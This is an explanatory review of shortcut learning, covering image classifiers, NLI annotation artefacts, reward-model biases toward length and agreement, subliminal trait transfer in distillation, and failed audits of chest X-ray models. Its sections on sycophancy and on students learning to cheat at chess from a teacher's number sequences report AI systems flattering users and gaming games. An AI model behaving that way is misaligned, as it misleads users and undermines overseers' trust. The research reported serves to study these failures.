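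*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for a version of this effect in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues developed the theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). In their simplest experiment, a network had to separate two classes of points on a plane. The network used both the horizontal and vertical positions when the classes overlapped slightly from left to right, but only the horizontal position when a small shift opened a narrow gap between them. Training for longer, changing the architecture and adding several common penalties made no difference.

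Pezeshki and colleagues prove that, for two linked features of unequal strength, making the stronger one stronger reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof treats the network as approximately linear in its weights, which real networks often are not. They note that this effect, called gradient starvation, can be useful if the dominant feature remains reliable, because ignoring weaker features can prevent the network from fitting noise.

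### Statistical and geometric skews

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan et al., 2020) explains how a linear classifier can adopt a shortcut even when the core feature would classify every training example correctly. The paper identifies two kinds of imbalance in the data, called skews.

A geometric skew concerns the size of the weights. Among the classifiers that fit all the examples with a margin of at least 1, gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest weights. Fitting many varied examples with the core feature alone can require large weights. If a shortcut works for most of them, the core feature is needed only for the exceptions, and the weights can be smaller overall. Nagarajan and colleagues calculate the ratio of the weight size needed to fit the exceptions to that needed to fit the whole dataset. The best classifier must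 rely heavily on the shortcut when this ratio is close to zero, but can rely on it only a little when the ratio is close to one.

The effect of a statistical skew depends on how long training runs. Examples that follow the shortcut outnumber the exceptions, so they push its weight up early in training. Later adjustments may bring the weight back down, but so slowly that developers stop training long before this is complete. The shortcut can therefore survive even when the classifier with the smallest weights would not use it.

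### Waterbirds and the size of the model

Many experiments on shortcuts use Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut from photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95 percent of waterbirds appear over water and 95 percent of landbirds over land. A model that used only the background would classify 95 percent of these images correctly but misclassify every waterbird over land and every landbird over water. Researchers therefore divide the images into four groups by bird type and background, and report worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four groups' accuracies.

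In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied how performance on the worst group depends on a model's size. An over-parameterized model has more adjustable numbers than it needs to fit every training example perfectly. They found that plain empirical risk minimization did badly on the worst group at any size. They then weighted each example by the inverse of its group's share of the data, so that rare combinations such as waterbirds on land counted as much as common ones.

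With these weights, smaller models did better on the worst group. On Waterbirds, a model with 90 random features had a worst-group test error of 26.6 percent, while models large enough to fit the training data perfectly had at least 42.4 percent. The second dataset, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities, and blond hair is much more common among the women. The smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6 percent on CelebA, and the largest networks exceeded 60 percent. The larger models had lower average error on both datasets, so a developer who compared averages would have chosen them.

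Sagawa and colleagues suggest that memorization explains the difference between small and large models. A small model cannot memorize the exceptions, so it has to learn a pattern that also fits them when training gives them extra weight. A large model can use the background for most images and memorize the rest. Its training error is then zero in every group, but it fails on new exceptions. In a simulation with 3,000 examples, increasing the model's size stopped being harmful when they replaced the spurious feature with noise or made the groups equal in size.

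The effect of a penalty depends on how the loss weights the exceptions, which is why Sagawa and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Bombari and Mondelli's. Sagawa and colleagues found that heavier penalties lowered worst-group error in large models, but they had given the exceptions extra weight. A penalty makes memorizing harder, so the extra weight has more effect. Bombari and Mondelli used an ordinary loss, in which the exceptions count no more than other examples, so a penalty has no such benefit.

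The models in the 2020 experiments were small by current standards, but the gap on Waterbirds remains. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a larger network pretrained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. Its worst-group accuracy fell well below its average accuracy, especially when they trained it on small subsets of the data.

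### Does the shortcut always win?

Much of the early theory simplified the network or assumed its internal features stayed fixed during training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) still relies on this kind of simplification to prove that networks learn spurious features faster than core features early in training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) avoids it for a two-layer network that learns both layers at once.

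The network sees a long list of values, each +1 or −1. The correct label is positive if the first two values differ and negative if they match. Neither value alone predicts the label, which makes the rule fairly hard to learn. The third value is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a fraction λ of cases (this λ is not the penalty).

Both features start to grow exponentially, but the shortcut starts far ahead because it is useful by itself. Once it is strong, it gives most examples a large margin, and the model almost stops learning the correct rule, much as Pezeshki and colleagues described. If exceptions become rare enough as the list gets longer, accuracy tends to 100 percent on ordinary examples and to zero on exceptions. This happens even when the model would have enough data to learn the correct rule if the shortcut were absent.

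A model can still learn the correct rule if exceptions to the shortcut are reasonably common. As the shortcut grows, errors on the exceptions add more to the training loss, which eventually stops the shortcut's growth. The correct rule can then catch up. In a simplified version with one unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar's formula implies that the correct rule grows more than four times as fast with 10 percent exceptions as with 1 percent. In simulations with enough exceptions, several units learned the correct rule, while others kept the shortcut.

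This supports the earlier claim that networks learn shortcuts first, but it qualifies the finding by Shah and colleagues that networks may use nothing else. In their main datasets, the simple feature always predicted the correct label, so the networks had no exceptions to learn from. LaBonte and Muthukumar have proved their account only for the case with very rare exceptions, and they support it in the other case with simulations and an idealized calculation.

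Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, reach a more optimistic conclusion about one common training method. Evolutionary game theory studies how successful strategies spread through a population. In their model, each training example is a player that can push the network's weights towards either the core feature or the shortcut. Its payoff is how much its own loss falls after an update. A strategy has a higher payoff when many other examples use it, because their pushes add up. The examples can therefore all end up pushing towards the core feature, or all towards the shortcut.

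Whether the shortcut or the core feature wins in the long run depends on how the algorithm computes its updates. Li and colleagues model training as a game in which the examples are the players. Full-batch gradient descent uses every example in each update, so each player's payoff depends on the overall mix. Under their assumptions, the shortcut then wins. Mini-batch gradient descent uses a small random group of examples for each update. Some groups happen to contain many examples that push towards the core feature, and those examples get high payoffs. Under a different set of conditions, the core feature then wins.

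One experiment trained a network to tell low handwritten digits from high ones. The digits were coloured red or green, and the colour matched the answer 90 percent of the time. Colour accounted for about 25 percent of the variation in the images and the digit category for about 17 percent, and the network learned colour first. It then fitted the training data perfectly, whether each update used all the training images or a batch of 128. Accuracy on test images was 97.10 percent with the full batch and 98.06 percent with batches of 128.

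The difference is small, and the test images had the same colour bias as the training images. Colour alone would have given about 90 percent accuracy, so both networks had learned much about the digits. The directions in which individual examples pushed the weights are better evidence. These directions still grouped the examples by colour after full-batch training, but grouped them by digit after mini-batch training. However, this is one simple dataset, and the theory's mathematical groups correspond only roughly to real mini-batches.

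LaBonte and Muthukumar also used mini-batches, and their network still learned the shortcut. This may be compatible with Li and colleagues' result, because LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof requires very large batches. Their simulations used 5,000 examples per batch, which averages out most of the randomness that helps the core feature in Li and colleagues' theory. LaBonte and Muthukumar's main theorem also requires exceptions to be very rare. Neither paper tests whether small batches would lead the network to learn the correct rule in the other's setting, so it is too early to treat small batches as a general remedy.

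Li and colleagues also found that random noise in the images strengthened the shortcut, whereas randomness in the choice of examples had weakened it. This suggests that noisy weather readings would make a network that forecasts rain depend more on the birds, as they do in the least-squares example.

Their theory assumes that separate parts of the network handle the core feature and the shortcut. In their own test, three of the 32 units in the last hidden layer identified the digit and a different unit identified the colour. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations show a similar split. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcut learning was spread through all the layers of image networks. Early layers mostly encoded the spurious feature, and later layers mostly lost the core one. This is compatible with the assumption, because a shortcut could have its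 own units in every layer. However, a split in the last layer is weak evidence for a split throughout a deep network.

### Would more data solve the problem?

The idea that shortcuts come from small datasets and disappear with more data holds for coincidences. Chance correlations between independent values weaken as observations accumulate, although a search through many series still finds some.

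More data does not remove a correlation that comes from a common cause or from the way people collected the data. If El Niño drives both the nesting and the rain, the link will hold in new seasons for as long as El Niño keeps doing so. If one photographer signs every picture of a waterbird, a million more of those pictures will also be signed. The two-input example already assumes unlimited data, and its model still puts most of the weight on the birds. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network likewise received new examples at every training step.

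A larger dataset might include exceptions, but a few of them make little difference to the average error. Suppose the bird count is unrelated to the rain in 5 percent of the training seasons. With unlimited data, least squares reduces the weight on the bird count only from 0.667 to 0.595. In the seasons when the two are unrelated, the error is still 1.10, which is worse than always predicting the average.

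The number of exceptions can still matter. When Dharmasiri and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller random subsets of Waterbirds, average accuracy stayed high but worst-group accuracy fell substantially. A random subset has roughly the same proportion of exceptions as the full dataset, but fewer of them for the network to learn from. More data of the same kind can therefore reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut, even if the correlation remains.

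The mix of training examples can matter more than the number. Sagawa and colleagues discarded images from the common groups until all groups were balanced, then trained a large model on the remaining images, less than 5 percent of the data. It did about as well as a small model trained on all the data, both on average and on the worst-performing group. Balancing is one of several training methods designed to counter shortcuts, and it requires developers to know which feature is spurious.

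Measuring the core feature more precisely can also help, even without more examples. If the engineers in the two-input example reduced the noise in the pressure reading from a variance of 1 to 0.1, least squares would cut the weight on the birds from 0.667 to 0.267. The error after the link broke would then be 0.24 instead of 1.28.

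## Do large language models learn spurious correlations too?

Large language models also learn spurious correlations, though often different ones from those an image classifier learns. Developers first train the model on a large part of the public web. At each step, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave the actual next token. Like the loss in the rain forecast, this loss has no term for causes. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of example answers and on people's ratings of its output.

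Training on broad data should weaken shortcuts that depend on how one team built one dataset, because the rest of the web contains exceptions. It does much less to weaken correlations found in most written text. Fine-tuning can also add new shortcuts, since it uses narrower data and rewards whatever the raters like.

### Annotation artefacts

The best-known early case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers built a dataset called SNLI by showing paid workers a sentence, the premise, and asking them to write three more, called hypotheses. One had to be definitely true given the premise (labeled entailment), one possibly true (neutral), and one definitely false (contradiction).

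Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it should have done little better than always guessing the most common label, which scores 34 percent, but it scored 67 percent. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it scored about 53 percent against a baseline of 35 percent.

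The workers had left clues, known as annotation artefacts. Many of them negated something to write a false sentence quickly, so "nobody" and "never" pointed to contradiction. They often wrote a true sentence by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Neutral sentences tended to be longer because workers added a purpose or a reason. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, which included an example that described two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors".

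Gururangan and colleagues then split the test questions into those their classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 86.5 percent overall, 93.4 percent on the first set and 72.7 percent on the second. The second score is far above guessing, so the model must have learned something about the relation between the sentences, but the artefacts had inflated its overall score. Deleting the easy examples would not have solved the problem, because removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two classes and make it a clue to those instead.

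Negation is still a clue to the label in SNLI. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the strongest signs of contradiction for a model given only the hypothesis. Having language models write the hypotheses doesn't avoid the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could often predict the labels of such hypotheses without the premise. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on those of other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that the models produce some of the same patterns.

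### Sentence form in place of meaning

A language model can also use the grammatical form of a question as a clue to its topic. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, describe a model that correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The second question is nonsense, but it has the same sequence of parts of speech as the first. Shaib and colleagues call such a sequence a syntactic template.

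To test this under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 statements about pairs such as a city and its country. Each type of relation had its own template. The models then completed statements in the original template, in a template from another subject, and in the original template with key words replaced by their opposites.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy, familiar template | Accuracy, borrowed template | Accuracy, familiar template with opposite meaning |
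|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

Accuracy roughly halved when the form changed but hardly moved when the meaning was reversed. The borrowed template would have done little harm if the models had simply memorized that Paris goes with France. But accuracy fell to between 0.13 and 0.24 when random words filled the familiar template, so the nonsense question about Paris is not typical.

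The experiment shows that models can learn this shortcut when the data strongly favor it. Shaib and colleagues deliberately used neutral wording, such as saying that one thing has a "fundamental association" with another, so the template was often the main clue to what sort of answer they wanted. A person given the same statement in an unfamiliar form might not know whether to name a country or a continent.

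They also tested finished models on existing tasks. When judging whether a tweet was positive or negative, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 with reworded versions of templates classed as familiar and 0.48 with the others. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.69 to 0.36, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 with both sets. In another experiment, changes in form also affected whether a model declined a harmful request.

These results are weaker evidence than the controlled test. Shaib and colleagues could not see which templates each model had been trained on for each example, so they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it. A light rewording of a prompt that worked will usually do better than a light rewording of one that failed, whatever the reason for the failure, so the method itself produces some of the drop. The scores for GPT-4o-mini on the tweets are also all multiples of one-eighth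 or one-ninth, which suggests very few test items. Only OLMo-2 is known to have been trained on these tasks.

### Do larger models rely less on shortcuts?

Shaib and colleagues found that on paraphrased statements, which kept the meaning but changed the form, accuracy within the familiar subject was 0.53 for the smallest OLMo-2 model and 0.84 for the largest. With borrowed templates, however, the largest model did no better than the smallest. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, did not remove the reliance on form either.

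In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) compared older models fine-tuned on single tasks. In MultiNLI, a hypothesis that repeats most of the premise's words usually follows from it. BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 84.9 percent on ordinary test questions and 62.4 percent on a test where this rule often fails. Its accuracy at spotting duplicate questions fell from 90.2 to 33.8 percent when word overlap was misleading.

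Larger versions of GPT-2 and T5 did somewhat better on the word-overlap test for inference. GPT-2 improved from 61.2 percent for the medium model to 70.8 percent for the large one, and T5 improved from 77.8 percent for the large model to 78.9 percent for the three-billion-parameter one. On misleading question pairs, both families improved by less than three points. Korakakis and colleagues' change to the training method improved the larger T5's scores on both tests by more than the increase in size had.

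In the waterbird experiments, larger networks did worse on new exceptions because they could memorize the ones in their training data. Those networks all trained on the same data, but a larger language model may also have pretrained on more text, so its size may not be the reason it scores better.

These studies don't establish what happens in the frontier models of 2026. The models Korakakis and colleagues compared are small by current standards, and the newest ones Shaib and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025. Shaib and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which produce intermediate steps before answering. Those steps could help a model avoid shortcuts, for example if it uses them to compare a premise and hypothesis clause by clause. But developers train these models to earn a reward, and if a shortcut earns it too, training can reinforce the shortcut, which the written steps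 may or may not reveal.

### Reward models, length and agreement

Much of the tuning after pretraining relies on a reward model. People compare two answers to the same request, and a second model learns to assign each answer a score r so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores. They want the score to measure quality, but the data only record which answer somebody chose. Longer answers often contain more useful detail, and people tend to like answers that agree with them, so length and agreement can both raise an answer's score even when they don't make the answer better.

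Modest preferences for length and agreement can together outweigh a preference for correctness. Suppose raters choose a correct answer over an incorrect one 65 percent of the time when the two are otherwise alike. Between equally good answers, they choose the longer one 60 percent of the time, and the one that agrees with the user 60 percent of the time. A 65 percent preference corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62, and a 60 percent preference to about 0.405. If these effects add, a long, incorrect answer that agrees with the user scores higher than a short, correct one that disagrees, because length and agreement together add 0.81 while correctness adds only 0.62.

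Tuning can make the problem worse because it optimizes for high scores. If raters prefer the longer answer 60 percent of the time, the tuned model can end up writing long answers almost every time. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, which limits this effect, but tuning still rewards length.

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that most of the increase in reward during tuning across three datasets came from longer answers. When they replaced the reward model with a rule that counted only length, they reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary tuning. The longer answers were not necessarily worse, though the evaluations may also have favoured length.

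Sycophancy is agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in five AI assistants. They then examined human preference data and found that raters were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

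Newer assistants have had the same problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. The company said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's combined changes had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

A sycophantic model would be a poor adviser to the engineers with the bird count. If they asked whether nesting birds explain the city's rain, the model might give a plausible mechanism to an engineer who clearly thought so, and an equally fluent explanation of why the link was a coincidence to one who suspected that.

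### Subliminal learning

In the cases so far, a person who knew what to look for could find the clue in the text. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which the training data have no visible connection to what the model learns from them. It occurs in distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's output.

In the main experiment, the researchers instructed the teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the output to leave only numbers, then fine-tuned the student model on them. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that the student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent without this training.

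The teacher's instruction to prefer owls affects both its answers about animals and, slightly, its choice of numbers. A reader couldn't infer the preference from what the numbers mean. The student can pick it up from them because it and the teacher started as copies of the same model, so both have the same internal links between numbers and animals.

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for why the shared starting point, or initialization, matters. A simplified version starts with a student whose weights are θ₀ and a teacher whose weights are θ₀ + d, where d is the small change that gave it the trait. For an input x, let J(x) be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)d. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

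s = η J(x)ᵀ J(x) d

where η is a positive step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

d · s = η |J(x)d|²

A square cannot be negative, so the step never points away from d, whether x is a question about owls or a list of numbers. If the student started from different weights, it would have its own matrix, and the overlap could be positive, negative or zero. The argument covers only one small step, and moving slightly towards the teacher's weights doesn't guarantee that the student will name owls.

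In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for the trait in the activations of two open models. Activations are the long lists of numbers that represent text inside a model. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifted its activations in a nearly constant direction, and fine-tuning the student on the numbers the teacher generated gradually shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. When the researchers removed this shift from the teacher while it generated the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. A shift taken from one model was much less useful for predicting another model's numbers, which would explain why the trait rarely transfers between different models.

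The student model may not have acquired a full preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that studies using teacher models that love owls cannot show whether the student picks up the teacher's liking for owls or only the concept of an owl.

### Is a shared starting point necessary?

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested the condition by varying how teacher and student were pretrained. Most of the experiments used Pythia models with 160 million parameters. The researchers compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, and counted the runs in which the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did.

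| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median increase in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Even in the last row, 5,010 runs beat every control, whereas chance would rarely have produced more than 586. Transfer can therefore happen without a shared starting point, but the typical effect is then close to zero. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models tended to need long training that damaged the student's general language ability. In another set-up, where the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

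Other results fit the stricter condition better. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.6 teacher to count letters in phrases, then had it answer unrelated requests. After training on those answers, students built from the same Qwen model improved from 27.3 percent accuracy at letter counting to as much as 59.8 percent. A student built from a different model, Nemotron, reached 9.5 percent, while its control reached 9.3 percent. The experiment compared only one pair of models, and an effect as small as the typical ones in Tang and colleagues' last two rows would have been hard to detect.

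Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions given with each question. A Qwen student model trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers with the instructions used in training and 12.9 percent without them. The original model's rate was 8.9 percent. However, Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA is not always necessary.

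Students can also pick up traits other than favourite animals. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game and trained students on its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model, even though they produced reasoning steps before their moves. But the students had learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens, which carry more information than the numbers alone. Dubiński and colleagues did not establish how much this matters in commercial training.

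Statistical analysis may be able to detect part of the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number appeared. This kept between 40 and 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia models, but at most 36 percent in OLMo models.

A teacher may not be needed. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) started with uniformly random numbers and calculated which of them would push a model towards naming a chosen animal. They then left some of the other numbers out of the training loss, and the model's stated favourite changed. The most effective numbers differed between models, even those built by the same recipe from different random starting weights. Predicting which animal a list of numbers will promote would therefore require knowing which model will train on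 it.

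## Why are these relationships hard to audit?

An audit of a model checks what its predictions depend on and whether they are likely to stay accurate in use. Held-out test data usually contain the same shortcuts as the training data, so a model that relies on those shortcuts can still score well on the test. Studies of chest X-rays show how misleading such scores can be.

### Held-out tests that share the flaw

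Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

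The model had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the NIH, and 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. Much of the higher score came from telling the hospitals apart. About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Identifying the hospital doesn't help rank patients within a single system, and there the same model's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

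To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, held-out data from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

A developer who picked the model with the best held-out score would have picked the one that did worst on the Indiana X-rays. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but in the unbalanced cases the gap between the last two columns is too large to be due to chance.

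During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams built models to detect the disease from X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical one. Its positive examples were 408 X-rays from scientific papers and websites, and its negative examples were about 112,000 X-rays from the NIH. Every consistent difference between the two sources, including the style of the marker that distinguishes the patient's left from right, therefore correlated with the diagnosis.

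DeGrave and colleagues report that a model for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out data but 0.76 on X-rays from hospitals in Spain, losing about half of its advantage over guessing. When they replaced the side marker in one X-ray of a patient without COVID-19 with one from a positive image, the model's estimated probability that the patient had the disease rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Collecting positive and negative images from the same region did not solve the problem. A model trained on the Spanish X-rays, which were collected this way, had an AUC of 0.995 on held-out data but 0.70 on the original collection.

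Testing a model at another hospital is a better check than a held-out test, but it can also miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If more men than women have the disease at both, a model can gain accuracy at both by recognizing men. Zech and colleagues describe another shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a model could learn to detect the tube. It might do well on X-rays from almost every hospital but would fail on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

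These models are old, but the 2025 study of X-ray models described in the first section found the same kind of hidden failure when researchers moved its models to a second hospital.

### Two inputs that always agree

A held-out test can fail even when nothing is wrong with how anyone collected the data. Suppose that in all 30 seasons on record, the city's pressure reading P and the bird count B are identical once the engineers put them on the same scale. Suppose also that the best forecast multiplies either one by 0.7. Then for any number w between 0 and 1,

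0.7 × P = 0.7 × B = 0.7 × (wP + (1 − w)B)

in every recorded season. A model that uses only pressure, one that uses only birds and one that mixes them all make the same forecasts, so they have the same errors. Holding back ten of the seasons for testing changes nothing, because the two inputs agree in those seasons too.

The models make different forecasts only when pressure and the bird count differ. If pressure is 2 in the next season and the bird count is −1, the pressure model forecasts rain 1.4 standard deviations above average and the bird model forecasts 0.7 below. An equal mixture of the two models forecasts 0.35 above.

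The engineers can enter a false bird count to find out which input a model uses, but this does not tell them which model to trust. To decide that, they need to know what happens to the rain when pressure and nesting diverge. They can wait for seasons when they do, or they can intervene, for example by keeping the birds from nesting to see whether nesting itself affects the rain.

Real inputs rarely match perfectly, but a close match causes nearly the same trouble. In ordinary least squares, the variance of the estimated weight on either of two inputs with correlation r is proportional to

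1 / (n(1 − r²))

where n is the number of observations. At a correlation of 0.99, the engineers would need about 50 times as many seasons to estimate the weights as precisely as they could with uncorrelated inputs. Thirty seasons would become 1,500.

### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which the most accurate model on the available data has to use the spurious feature. The earlier forecast with a noisy pressure reading was a structural conflict, because the birds carried information about the rain that the pressure reading lacked. When the inputs are identical, a model that ignores the birds is just as accurate, but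 nothing in the procedure favors it.

One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, and the early data determine only this difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 5 and a β of 0.15 with a D of 20 both give growth of 0.1 per day, so they fit the first weeks equally well. But the model predicts that about 6 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 30 percent in the second.

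D'Amour and colleagues also studied models that predict eye pressure from genes, using data from the UK Biobank, a large medical database. People tend to inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so many variants are almost interchangeable as predictors, and researchers usually group them into clusters and keep one from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that kept different variants. All did about equally well on held-out data from the mainly British population used for training. On people the researchers classed as non-British, performance varied much more, and a model's rank was only weakly related to its rank on the British data (rank correlation 0.135). The standard rule for choosing variants did no better than choosing at random.

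In neural networks, the seed, an arbitrary number that determines the random starting weights, can have the same effect. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in details such as the seed for tasks in vision, medicine and language, and in each field found differences that the held-out scores did not reveal. They report that changing the seed alone can produce models with different shortcuts. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the COVID-19 researchers audited hundreds of slightly different models to allow for this kind of variation.

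An audit of one trained model may therefore not apply to the next version, even if the developers use the same data and code. If the city retrains its forecast every year, the engineers would have to repeat their checks each time.

### Cues that nobody thought to check

An auditor who suspects a particular shortcut can compare cases with and without it. The bird count is easy to suspect because it has its own named column in the data. An image has no such columns, and the cue may be something people rarely notice.

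Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify whether a portable X-ray came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department, with no errors on more than 6,000 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so the department was a potential shortcut for predicting it. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency department's images with light and dark reversed. The researchers realized this only after looking through the images by hand. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that even contrast and sharpness can act as shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays.

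Explanation methods aim to show what a trained model relies on, which should help auditors find spurious correlations. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three kinds. Feature attribution scores the parts of an input by their influence on the prediction, often shown as a heat map over an image. Concept activation measures how much a concept chosen by a person, such as stripes, affects the output. Training point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

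The researchers planted spurious signals in image datasets and trained models that demonstrably relied on them. They then tested whether each method would reveal the signal to someone who did not know what it was. None did so reliably, and the methods did especially poorly on signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution also pointed to spurious signals that a model did not use.

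Heat maps did draw attention to the side markers in the COVID-19 study. A marker is small, visible and in a place where radiologists do not look for disease, so a person can recognize the problem at once. DeGrave and colleagues also checked the finding by moving the markers between images. Heat maps are less useful when the cue runs through the whole picture. On average, the network that Zech and colleagues trained could identify the hospital with at least 95 percent confidence from any one of about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray. A map of those regions would cover most of the image without showing what they had in common.

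Not all the evidence is against explanation methods. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common way to score different methods on unknown signals and argues that some may be effective. But like the earlier test, this kind of evaluation often relies on signals that researchers planted, so a method that scores well may still miss a cue nobody has imagined. The next section describes methods that have found real shortcuts.

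### Recorded race in medical images

Researchers sometimes know that a signal exists but cannot find it. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy et al., 2021) describes networks trained to predict patients' recorded race from medical images, which radiologists cannot do by eye. The journal version (Gichoya et al., 2022) reports AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, including X-rays from other hospitals.

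The researchers tested whether proxies could explain the result. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the distribution of diseases did so with an AUC of 0.61. They then covered parts of the images and filtered out fine or coarse detail, but no single region or level of detail accounted for the signal. The networks could still predict race from images so degraded that a person could hardly recognize them as X-rays.

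William Lotter reported in 2024 that the technical settings used to take and process chest X-rays influence these predictions. This may explain part of the result, but it does not identify a feature that an auditor could simply remove.

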